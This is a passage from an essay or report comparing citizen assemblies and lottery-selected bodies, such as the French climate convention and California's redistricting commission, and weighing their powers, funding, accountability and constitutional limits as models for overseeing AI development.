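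A more serious test came in 2025. Texas had redrawn its congressional districts mid-decade for partisan gain, and California's Democratic leaders sought to offset the effect by asking voters to amend the state constitution and adopt a congressional map drawn by the legislature. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 50* (2025) notes that the new map did not have to follow the state rules that bind the commission, such as the ban on considering political parties. Voters approved the amendment with 64.4% of the vote, according to the California Secretary of State's *November 4, 2025, Statewide Special Election State Ballot Measure* (2025). The docket for the U.S. Supreme Court's *No. 25A839* (2026) records that the court refused to block the map in February 2026.

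The commission survived, and the California Secretary of State's voter guide (2025) says that it will resume drawing congressional maps in 2031 and that its maps for the state legislature remain in force. Overriding it took a constitutional amendment and a special election in which 11.6 million people voted, whereas the French government could drop or dilute the convention's proposals without asking voters. Binding power therefore made the citizens' decision much harder to reverse and the reversal much more public, though it did not make the decision final.

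Californians suspended their own commission's map because Texas was not showing the same restraint. A citizen body that ordered American developers to slow down would be most vulnerable to a similar argument, that Chinese developers were not slowing down.

California's rules are also unusually well suited to a binding decision. They give the commission a single task, a deadline and legal criteria. If it fails to agree on a map, the state's supreme court appoints special masters to draw one, so a party can't keep the old districts by causing a deadlock. Frazier's plan for a council on model constitutions has no such fallback.

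A body with binding power also needs identifiable people who can answer for its decisions. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) think that AI-written summaries of public opinion, like those in Landemore's chatbot consultation, can reveal common ground, but they warn against using them for binding decisions. A summary depends on what its designers count as representative, and different choices could produce a different "will of the people" from the same answers.

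### Setting the agenda

The Citizens' Council in Ostbelgien has had the clearest agenda-setting power of any body chosen by lot, although parliament now supplies at least one of the topics. In France, by contrast, an organic law of January 2021 gave the task of organising citizen consultations to the CESE, an advisory council of civil society representatives, according to the Sénat. In September 2026 the CESE announced the first convention it would hold on its own initiative ("autosaisine"), with 150 citizens drawn by lot to discuss public finances (CESE, 2026). The CESE's appointed members, not the citizens, still choose the subject.

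A body that chooses its own subjects can look as if nobody wants its advice. A budget amendment put forward in the Assemblée nationale made this argument against the CESE, proposing to cut the council's funding by €5 million, or almost 15%. It cited the fact that most of the council's 31 publications in 2023 were self-initiated as a sign of how little notice the authorities took of them. An assembly on AI might be safer if ministers requested some of its subjects and its members chose the others, with a guaranteed share for each.

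Citizens can also influence an agenda without a formal right to do so. According to Averchenkova and colleagues, several of the French convention's proposals were not part of the established political debate before it met. The president had given the convention a broad question, which helped. A panel that a company asks about the tone of its chatbot has much less room to raise something new.

### Vetoes

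The citizen bodies that choose members by lottery, from the Danish panels to the Global Citizens' Assembly, cannot veto a technology. Britain's fertility authority comes closest to a citizen body with that power, but ministers appoint its lay members. California's referendum also gives citizens a veto, though the whole electorate holds it.

The rule for what happens when a veto holder fails to act matters as much as the veto itself. If a panel had ten days to rule on an AI model and reached no decision, approval by default would reward the developer for submitting complicated evidence late, while refusal by default would let a few members block every release by prolonging the discussion. A compromise based on California's special masters would pass undecided cases to a regulator with its own short deadline, so that neither side could count on winning by delay. The regulator would have to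 publish its reasons.

### The bodies and proposals side by side

| Body | Members | Power | Who must comply or reply | Who pays | Who picks topics and experts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish Board of Technology | Appointed board; lot for panels | Advice | Nobody | Annual state grant | Board chose topics; panels chose questions | Closed in 2012; a foundation continues |
| Ostbelgien | Lot | Agenda-setting, advice | Parliament | Parliament | Citizens' Council, with parliament's suggestions | Since 2019 |
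| Paris Citizens' Assembly | Lot | Advice | City council, under its own rules | City | Assembly and city | Exists |
| Brussels and Walloon committees | Lot, plus politicians | Advice | The parliament concerned | The parliament concerned | Mainly parliament | Exist |
| European Citizens' Panels | Lot | Advice | Nobody | European Commission | Commission | Recurring, without a legal basis |
| French climate convention | Lot | Advice | President, by promise only | State, through the CESE | President set the question; organisers and members found experts | Ended in 2021 |
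| California's commission | Vetting, then lot for 8 of 14 | Binding | State must use its maps; voters or courts can overturn them | State, by statutory formula | Constitution sets the task; commission hires advisers | Exists; congressional role resumes in 2031 |
| British fertility authority | Ministers appoint a lay majority | Binding, including refusal | Clinics | Clinics' fees and a state grant | Applications set the cases; authority picks advisers | Since 1990 Act |
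| German nuclear waste committee | Parliament elects 12; lot and election supply 6 | Advice, with access to files | Agencies must answer questions | Federal budget | Committee | Exists |
| AI company consultations | Company or its partners recruit | Advice | Nobody | Company | Mostly the company | Occasional |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Appointed experts | Binding on posts; advice on policy | Meta | Trust funded by Meta | Board, within Meta's limits | Since 2020 |
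| Global Citizens' Assembly | Lot | Advice | Nobody | Voluntary funding | Organisers | Since 2024 |
| European Citizens' Assembly | Lot | More than advice; form unsettled | EU institutions | No funder yet | Assembly | Proposed |
| GAIA | Lot | Binding limits | Companies, if states enforce them | No funder yet | Assemblies, with experts accountable to them | Proposed |
| Landemore and Tang's assembly | Lot | Advice, as a trusted witness | Nobody | No funder yet | Unsettled | Proposed |
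| Edinburgh assembly | Lot, perhaps with affected groups | Advice | Unsettled | No funder yet | Unsettled; university offers to be partner | Proposed |
| People's AI Constitution Council | Lot | Binding on federal purchases | Developers that want contracts | No funder yet | Developers and others submit texts; CAISI screens them | Proposed |
| Panels that score models | Lot | Advice to buyers | Agencies give a preference | No funder yet | A federal commission | Proposed |
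| AIRA | Lot, six per country | Binding by consent | Companies that sign | No funder yet | Its legislature | Draft |
| AI release panel | Lot, from a trained pool | Veto | Developer | No funder yet | Applications set the cases | No detailed plan |

Most of the strongest powers in the lottery column belong to bodies that have been proposed but not created. Their designers have said much more about membership than about funding.

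### What a body costs

The French government detailed the climate convention's costs in its reply to *Coût de la convention citoyenne pour le climat*, a written question from Sitzenstuhl, a member of parliament. The total was €5,974,675, or about €40,000 per member. Facilitation cost €2.1 million, more than four times the €489,000 paid to members. They got €86.04 a day, the rate for jurors in serious criminal trials, plus €10.03 an hour if they lost earnings. Selecting the members cost €282,000.

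The California Citizens Redistricting Commission costs more and spends the money differently. Its *Budget as of June 30, 2020* (2020) lists $16.8 million for the 2020 round. The state auditor, who runs the selection, received $5.2 million of this, and another $4.3 million was set aside for lawsuits over the final maps. An advisory assembly seldom needs such a reserve, but a panel that could refuse a release would need one, because an AI developer could afford to sue over every refusal.

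### Five ways to pay

An *annual state grant* is the simplest arrangement and the easiest to cut. The Danish parties removed one as part of a deal on another matter. A grant can also be too small from the start. By April 2023, France's convention on the end of life had cost an estimated €4.7 million, which alone was more than parliament had voted, according to the Sénat (2023). A body in that position has to ask for more money from the politicians whose policies it is examining.

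When a citizen body shares its host's budget, the host can shrink the body without announcing a cut, so it helps if outsiders can see the accounts. The climate convention's budget was part of the CESE's, according to a ministerial answer in the Assemblée nationale. A later Assemblée nationale finance report recommended that the CESE publish its accounts.

A statutory budget gives politicians less discretion over funding. The 2016 text of the California Government Code's *Citizens Redistricting Commission Budget, Fiscal Oversight* requires the legislature to fund each round of redistricting for three years. The sum must be at least $3 million or the cost of the previous round, whichever is greater, adjusted for inflation.

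This formula protects the commission's funding from a hostile legislature and from inflation, which had weakened the Danish Board. But it rewards spending, since money saved in one round lowers the minimum for the next. The state also keeps some control. In 2020 the commission had to notify the finance department and a legislative committee before drawing on parts of its budget.

The formula is weaker between redistricting rounds. The California state budget's *Citizens Redistricting Initiative* for 2015–16 proposed half a staff position. In a note for a meeting with the finance department, the California Citizens Redistricting Commission (2023) listed basic needs, including an address for receiving legal papers and a way to keep its meeting recordings available. Such limited support may be enough for a body with one job every ten years, but a body overseeing AI would need a permanent secretariat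 because nobody can predict when the next important release will come.

An *endowment* produces income from a lump sum. A body that drew 3% of its capital each year would need €200 million to spend €6 million annually. Nobody could then cut its budget in a bad year, but poor investments could reduce its income, and the donor's conditions might apply for as long as the money lasted. Meta's trust protected the Oversight Board's income but not the rules the Board applied. An endowment for an AI body should therefore have trustees whom the donor cannot appoint or remove, and a purpose broad enough to cover dangers that nobody foresaw when it began.

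A *levy on developers* would make the industry pay for its own oversight, as British fertility clinics do through their fees. Its revenue would grow with the industry and would not rely on donations, but it can make the overseer depend on the companies it oversees. If the body earned a fee for each model it approved, it would lose money by refusing one. A charge on every application would be better, and an annual charge better still. If the levy were proportional to revenue, a company with half the market would pay half of it, and could threaten to move abroad.

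The government could collect the levy and pay the body a fixed sum, so that the body's income wouldn't change if a company left. But if the money passed through an ordinary annual budget, politicians could spend it on something else. To prevent this, the law would have to reserve the money for the body and set the amount for several years.

*Philanthropy* can start a body fastest because it requires no legislation. It is also the least certain source of funding, because a donor can lose interest after one grant or favour the subjects it already cares about. Donors in this field often made their money in technology, and some may hold shares in AI companies. A body could refuse gifts from anyone with such holdings and limit any one donor to a tenth of its income, but a new organisation short of money would find both rules hard to keep.

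A body's independence depends on more than its funding. Terra Nova's *Citizen’s Climate Convention* argues that which institution hosts future conventions matters less than principles fixed in law, including independent organisers, varied sources of information and a clear commitment from whoever asks for their advice. These principles would protect a body from interference by its host, but a legislature can follow all of them and still provide too little money to hold an assembly.

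### Which combinations have lasted

The fertility authority has a founding law from 1990, a steady income and a task that somebody has to perform. California's commission, which has now drawn two sets of maps, also has a founding law, a steady income and a necessary task. If the two bodies were abolished, Britain would need another way to license clinics and California would need somebody else to draw its districts. No comparable work stopped when Denmark closed its Board. A necessary task therefore protects a body better than praise for good work does, although the Board lasted about 26 years without such a task.

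In 2010, before the commission had drawn a map, 59% of California's voters also rejected a proposal to abolish it. Their support had limits, as the 2025 vote showed, but an obscure advisory body lacks such support. Ostbelgien's assemblies also rest on a law, but it is too early to say whether they would survive a parliament that disliked them.

Bodies with stronger formal powers have had more certain effects, but on narrower subjects. All the maps that California's commission approved in 2011 and 2021 took effect, while the French government carried out a fifth of the climate convention's recommendations unchanged. But the commission only draws electoral boundaries, whereas the convention's proposals covered housing, food, transport, work and consumption. No government is likely to give 150 people binding control over all of those.

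The powers may not have caused the whole difference. Legislatures probably give binding powers mostly to bodies whose decisions they can tolerate, and in California voters imposed the commission on the legislature. For AI, the most durable design would probably give citizens power over a narrow decision that developers could not bypass, with funding guaranteed by law for several years. California has come closest to this, though the lottery fills only eight of the commission's 14 seats.

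## Objections to permanent citizen oversight, and the replies

Guaranteed funding and a binding vote would protect a citizen body from hostile politicians. But they would also make it even harder for voters to control, which strengthens the main philosophical objection to it.

### Nobody can vote the members out

An MP who ignores her constituents may lose her seat, but citizens drawn by lot have no mandate from the public, do not face election, and are free to decide as they see fit. Lafont and Urbinati, in *Why Citizens’ Assemblies should not have Decision-making Power*, argue that elections make representatives accountable, whereas a lottery requires the public to defer to people it did not choose, which Lafont calls "blind deference". They also expect the members' opinions to diverge from the public's, because the members hear and discuss evidence that the rest of the public does not.

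One objection to a permanent assembly that works alongside a parliament is that, when the two disagree, either parliament prevails and the assembly is only advisory, or the assembly prevails and a few hundred people overrule the representatives of millions.

Lafont made a more practical point in the panel discussion *Debating Sortition* (Hennig, Lafont and colleagues, 2023). A law on masks or vaccines works only if people comply, and an assembly has convinced only its own members. This problem matters less for the release of an AI model, since only a few companies have to comply. But it would matter for a long slowdown that delayed new medicines, because voters who had never heard the reasons for the slowdown could elect a government that promised to end it.

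Landemore replies that critics give accountability too much weight. According to Vandamme's *Citizens’ assemblies and accountability*, she considers it a matter of good governance rather than a test of whether a system is democratic. Designers should first make an institution equal and inclusive, then find ways to hold its members to account. For example, a second jury drawn by lot could judge their conduct. In *Reply to Critics*, Landemore answers a different group of critics and accepts that a lottery is not enough to make the whole system legitimate. It also needs referendums, which citizens should be able to start by collecting signatures.

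Landemore also expects a random sample to stay closer to public opinion than elected politicians do. The French climate convention offers some support for this. In DemNext's *Politics Without Politicians*, she says that polls found public support for 13 of the convention's 14 main proposals. But the members had turned down a referendum because they were convinced that the public would vote against them. The polls suggest that they were wrong, though it is easier to approve of a proposal in a poll than to live with its consequences. The episode also shows a weakness in Landemore's reply, because a referendum cannot make an assembly accountable if the assembly can decline to hold one.

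Vandamme considers other ways to hold members to account. Elections do this badly, since voters sometimes punish politicians for droughts and floods, but elections at least discourage politicians from openly breaking widely shared norms. An assembly could publish its reasons and answer questions from the press. The public could also have a right of collective recall, under which enough signatures would trigger a vote on dissolving the whole assembly. Latvia, Slovakia and six Swiss cantons have this right for elected parliaments.

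Members who must defend themselves in public are easier to pressure, and many people would decline to serve, since 40% of Americans say they fear speaking in front of an audience. Recalls would carry a particular risk in AI oversight, because a developer angry about a refusal could pay people to collect the signatures needed to trigger one. Vandamme suggests a high threshold, which would make this more expensive but not impossible.

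These replies work well for bodies that advise or set an agenda, because elected officials still make the decisions. They work less well for One Project's GAIA, whose assemblies would set binding limits for the whole world. But Lafont and Urbinati compare citizens drawn by lot with elected representatives, and in most countries a company's executives now decide whether to release a frontier model, with no elected representative involved in the decision. The public defers to those executives as blindly as it would to a citizen panel. A release panel would take power from the executives rather than from voters, as long as the legislature could still overrule it.

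Lafont and Urbinati would rather use assemblies to give the wider public more influence. Campaign groups would collect a fairly small number of signatures for a proposal, and an assembly would then review and improve it. Parliament would have to discuss the result, or the public would vote on it. This model is attractive for AI because people outside the assembly would choose the subjects. But it depends on people signing, and few signed public proposals in Ostbelgien or the British petition for an assembly on AI. Better-organised groups could collect more signatures, but some would have AI industry funding.

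### Lobbyists, insiders and the secretariat

Supporters of choosing members by lottery often say it prevents corruption. In the forum on a European assembly, Nicolaidis argues that members who serve for a few months have no career to protect, and that lobbyists don't have time to win them over. Bellamy replies that amateurs may be easier to lobby than professional politicians, and Seubert asks how amateurs could ever deal with powerful interests on equal terms.

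Samuel Bagg, a political scientist who took part in the panel with Lafont, thinks the interests that distort elections would also find ways to influence members chosen by lottery. This might even be easier, because the members have no party or social group behind them. He admits that nobody can be certain of this. But a permanent body would give lobbyists time to learn how to influence it. A developer could study which arguments had persuaded earlier panels, get to know the staff, and fund the research centres that supply expert witnesses.

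In *Rotation, task definition and an increased membership*, Smith and Owen worry that a single assembly dealing with many subjects would develop the faults of a parliament, with members trading votes and lobbyists targeting individuals. They propose instead to draw a pool of at least several thousand people every couple of years and select a separate jury from it for each task. Most members of the pool would attend only an online orientation.

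A larger pool makes targeted lobbying much less effective. Suppose a developer has secretly won over 12 people in the pool, and organisers draw panels of 24. About 94% of panels will include at least one of the 12 if the pool has 120 members, like the reserve pool for release panels, but only about 9% will if it has 3,000. However, organisers could train and vet 120 people thoroughly, while 3,000 would get little more than the online orientation. Panels from the larger pool would therefore need more time to prepare, a serious drawback when a developer is waiting for a decision.

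Frequent rotation also makes members more dependent on the permanent staff. A member who serves for three months cannot know which experts the secretariat left out, or how another wording of the question might have changed the discussion. Vandamme points out that an assembly may depart from public opinion for good reasons, such as better information or closer attention to a minority, or because its organisers chose a biased sample, question or set of experts. Outsiders may be unable to tell which of these happened. He concludes that organisers should perhaps be more accountable than the members.

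He suggests a steering committee that includes members of different parties or others who answer to parliament. This would give voters some indirect control over the secretariat, but politicians would regain influence over the choice of experts. He also suggests having a second body of citizens check whether the organisers followed the rules. For AI, the secretariat could also publish the names of all the experts nominated by developers and their critics, including those it rejected, and let the panel call any of them. The members should write their own questions, like the lay panels in Denmark. These measures would make bias easier to notice, but the staff would still have influence because somebody has to write the first briefing.

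### Models that change every few weeks

Citizen bodies also have to keep up with the technology. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that individual models are a poor target for regulation. Developers already update their models almost every week, and future models may learn continuously, so there may be no single release for a panel to approve. Definitions of a frontier model also go out of date. Reasoning models, which developers train further to work through problems step by step, were plainly at the frontier, but some thresholds written before they appeared would have missed them.

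Delay also achieves less when others catch up quickly. Ball estimates that any capability becomes about ten times cheaper within about a year, which brings it within reach of more people. A panel that refused one company's model might therefore give society some months to prepare, but it could not stop the capability from spreading for long.

Ball proposes regulating the companies, including their research practices, internal processes and security. A citizen panel could do this too, by examining how a developer tests, secures and updates all its models and setting conditions that apply to every version until the next review. This would suit people who meet a few times a year much better than approving updates would. The panel could not stop a dangerous update between reviews, so officials would still need the power to intervene within hours.

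### Evidence that the public cannot see

Ordinary people already handle secrets in American courts. A federal grand jury of 16 to 23 citizens decides whether to bring criminal charges. Its members meet in private, can demand documents and may serve for 18 months, and the law forbids them to disclose what happens in those meetings. Trial jurors don't need a security clearance to see classified evidence, although under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 a judge can let prosecutors replace a secret document with a summary.

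Jurors usually consider a past crime, whereas members of an AI panel might learn about an attack that still works. But panel members would rarely need instructions for carrying it out. They could judge a model's risks from how often an attack succeeded, how much skill it required and how well the safeguards worked. Most commercial secrets are even less relevant, since a panel can assess how a company controls a model without knowing the model's architecture.

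It is harder to settle who decides what the summary leaves out. In court, a judge can compare the summary with the original. A panel would need someone with the same access who worked for neither the developer nor the minister responsible for AI. Without such a person, it could end up like a grand jury, where the prosecutor presents the evidence, the defence has no right to take part, and jurors have usually approved the charges. A panel that met in private and heard only from the developer and its chosen testers would probably approve most releases too.

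Secrecy also makes the accountability problem worse. If the public can't remove the members, it has to judge them by their published reasons, and secret evidence limits what those can include. A panel could still publish its votes, its general reasons and the kinds of evidence it asked for but did not get. Like METR at Anthropic, it should also be free to say whether it agreed with any cuts to what it published. This would let the public judge whether the panel had done its job, but not whether it had reached the right answer.

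### What two constitutions allow

Article I of the US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which can let agencies make rules if it gives them a guiding principle. The Supreme Court has been more suspicious of laws that give public power to private people. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), it struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set hours and wages for the rest of the industry. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a telecommunications fund that a private company helps to run, partly because a federal agency kept control of the decisions.

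Unlike the coal producers, citizens drawn by lot would not compete with the companies they judged. But if they remained private individuals, an agency would probably need the power to reject their decisions. If Congress gave the citizens binding power directly, they would probably have to be formally appointed as federal officers, like the members of Frazier's council. American citizens could hold binding power over AI releases, but it would be legally safer for an agency to turn each decision into a formal order.

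Under Article 3 of the French constitution, the people exercise national sovereignty through their representatives and by referendum, and "no section of the people" may claim that power for itself. An assembly of 150 that made laws on its own would look much like such a section. But since 1989 France's Constitutional Council has accepted that parliament may let independent authorities make rules of limited scope and content. A panel that applied a test written by parliament would therefore be easier to defend under the constitution than an assembly that wrote the test itself.

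Both countries' constitutions leave room for citizens to exercise a narrow power under a law passed by elected representatives, which is close to what the British fertility authority does, but neither would easily accommodate an assembly with the final say over AI policy in general. In France, a referendum could avoid part of the problem and would also provide the public approval that Landemore wants.

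### Participation as cover

A government or company may use a citizen body to make a decision it has already taken look democratic. According to Elstub and Khoban's *Citizens’ assemblies*, two of the most prominent criticisms of assemblies are that organisers manipulate them too much and that public authorities easily co-opt them. Even Nicolaidis, who wants a permanent assembly, worries about "citizen-washing".

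The political scientist Christopher Achen made a similar charge against the Irish assembly on abortion. In a passage Landemore quotes, he calls it a largely successful effort to make the assembly "take the blame for crossing the Roman Catholic Church". Landemore replies that the assembly made a difference if politicians could not have changed the law without it. This is a good reply, since an assembly can be useful to politicians and still have an effect. But Irish voters also had to approve the change in a referendum, whereas a company can quote a citizen panel in a press release without facing any such vote.

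Landemore also cites an OECD finding that authorities accepted at least half of the recommendations in 81% of 55 cases, which is evidence against the claim that assemblies never change anything. But the OECD had collected more than 600 cases, and the 55 with data may be those whose organisers had good results to report. Accepting a recommendation is also easier than carrying it out, and an authority may accept one because it already planned to do the same thing.

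To test whether a panel influences decisions, the company or ministry could give an independent body a sealed record of its plans before the panel met, which the body would publish after the decision. If the plans and the decision matched every time, the panel would have had little influence, although a company that expected a critical panel might already have moderated its plans.

Revel and Pénigaud warn against using AI-written summaries of public opinion to justify political decisions already made. People whose survey answers went into such a summary might never learn how a company had used them. Assembly members have an advantage here because they know what they agreed and can say publicly that the company misrepresented it. A permanent body could speak up for former members, who might otherwise have no platform after their assembly ended.

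A citizen body might also duplicate parliament's work. Landemore herself warns that adding assemblies without reducing the power of elected bodies could lead to "conflicts of legitimacy and system paralysis". She wants elected bodies to give up some power, which few are likely to do willingly. Smith and Owen offer a more practical answer, which is to give juries only negative powers, such as sending a proposal back for further consideration, because the public can't hold juries to account as it can elected politicians. On AI, a jury could make a regulator reconsider, once, its approval of a developer's safety plan and explain the result. This would avoid creating a rival source of rules, but the regulator could approve the same plan again.

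### Private certifiers

Ball would give private organisations the main role in oversight. A government would authorise and oversee several of them, and developers could choose whether to take part. If one of these certifiers confirmed that a developer had met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over harm caused by customers who misused its models. The certifiers would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. Ball doubts that a single government regulator would adapt quickly enough.

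This plan deals with speed and secrecy better than a citizen panel could, because a certifier's permanent staff could follow each update and sign confidentiality agreements. The plan also includes government oversight, which SAFA, the standards body the big developers have proposed, would lack.

It does less well on accountability and capture. Voters cannot remove the certifiers either, although a government could presumably withdraw their authorisation. Competition might lead developers to choose the most lenient certifier. Ball includes safeguards against this, but the risk remains. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks could choose which credit rating agencies to pay, and the agencies gave high ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed.

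The public would also lose some of its right to sue under the scheme. If a criminal used a certified model to empty someone's bank account, the victim might have no claim against the developer. Whether better safety practices are worth that loss is a value judgment that neither the certifiers nor the developers can make for the victim.

Citizens could take part in such a system without doing the certifiers' work. Bagg thinks that people chosen by lot resist capture best when they have a simple, limited oversight task. Each year, a new jury could hear from a certifier, its critics and people harmed by certified models, then recommend whether the government should renew the certifier's authorisation. The jury would not need to follow weekly updates, and an elected minister would still make the final decision.
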